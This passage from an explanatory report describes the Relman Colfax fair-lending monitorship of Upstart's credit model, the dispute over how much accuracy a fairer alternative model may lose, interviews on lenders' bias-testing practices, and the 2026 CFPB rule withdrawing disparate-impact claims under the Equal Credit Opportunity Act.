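Even an accurate model may have an alternative that works about as well and leaves a smaller gap. The monitor looked for one at Upstart by trying many combinations of the existing input variables and different training settings. It measured each version's error in predicting the money that loans would bring in. The 2022 report concentrates on two candidates.

| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
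|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval gap for Black applicants | Smaller | Smaller still, with ratios of at least 0.90 for all groups |
| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew was false. Model 2 predicted default as well as the existing model did.

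Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its software before the analysis was finished. The monitor instead recommended that, in future searches, Upstart accept a fairer model if its average error fell within the uncertainty of the existing model's average error, which had a standard error of about 10 points.

Upstart refused. It wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly, and argued that the monitor's rule would make its predictions unacceptably inaccurate. Upstart depends on money from lenders and investors, who care a great deal about accuracy.

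A small example shows where they disagreed. Suppose the existing model has errors of 80, 95, 100, 105 and 120 on five portions of the data, and a fairer model's error is 5 points higher on each. The existing model's average error is 100, with a standard error of 6.5, so the fairer model's average of 105 falls within the monitor's range. But the fairer model did worse by the same amount on every portion, so there is little doubt that it is less accurate on data like these.

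Upstart's method is the better way to find out whether a difference is real. The monitor was right that a real difference may be too small to matter, which is the same distinction as between a p-value and an effect size. But the monitor's rule doesn't measure importance either, because a standard error depends on how much testing the analyst does. With 15 portions of data instead of five, the monitor's range would have shrunk from about 10 points to about 5, although the cost of a prediction error would not have changed. A limit on lost profit would be a better measure of importance, provided the two sides could agree on how to estimate it.

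The monitor tested whether such differences last. One alternative was 8.9 points worse than a baseline model on loans from the training period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. This supports the view that small differences may disappear once a model is in use, though the researchers had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's variables.

The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this point. In its final report, Relman Colfax wrote that Upstart had adopted nearly all the firm's other recommendations, including the 0.90 cut-off for approvals. The firm warned that lenders will rarely adopt a fairer model if it must perform exactly as well as the existing one, and that elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". Developers tune the existing model to do well on the chosen accuracy measure, so most alternatives will score at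 least slightly worse.

### What lenders do in practice

Disagreements like Upstart's are common. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending team, and participants named the adverse impact ratio and the standardised mean difference among the usual tests. Many described BISG as standard, and one credited this largely to a paper on the method from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator. The tests themselves had no such shared standard. One engineer was unsure whether they had ever seen two institutions test for bias and search for alternatives in exactly the same way.

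Most searches were much simpler than the one at Upstart. The main method was to remove one variable at a time and retrain the model. Several participants thought this no longer worked for complex models, because the remaining variables can often supply the same information as the one removed. A few lenders trained thousands of candidate models and picked the fairest of those whose performance was within 1 or 2 per cent of the best.

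Many companies would accept almost no loss of accuracy. One outside specialist said modellers would argue that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. Another found this inconsistent, because lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 per cent before they retrain it. At many lenders, the people who build models cannot see the bias test results, because the company fears they might use race in the model. One engineer said colleagues were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it.

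The sample did not include smaller lenders or state regulators, and participants may have described their employers' work too favourably. Even so, some admitted to doing little, including a lawyer who said their bank often did no statistical testing on models that used ordinary credit data because it was unclear what the bank would change as a result.

### The law in late 2026

The federal government no longer supports disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *Final Rule* (2026), published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, amended the regulation that implements the act. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency has said the act does not authorise such claims. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that it does, and the rule does not settle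 the matter. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes another case, in the District of Columbia. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to continue disparate-impact analysis, because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. But the Fair Housing Act does not cover ordinary personal loans like those in the fintech study.

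The change may affect testing more than a court ruling would. Participants in the interview study said they worried more about regulators' regular examinations than about lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, their institution would not review its models for bias. The interviews took place before the CFPB issued its rule, so they do not show how many lenders have since cut back on testing.
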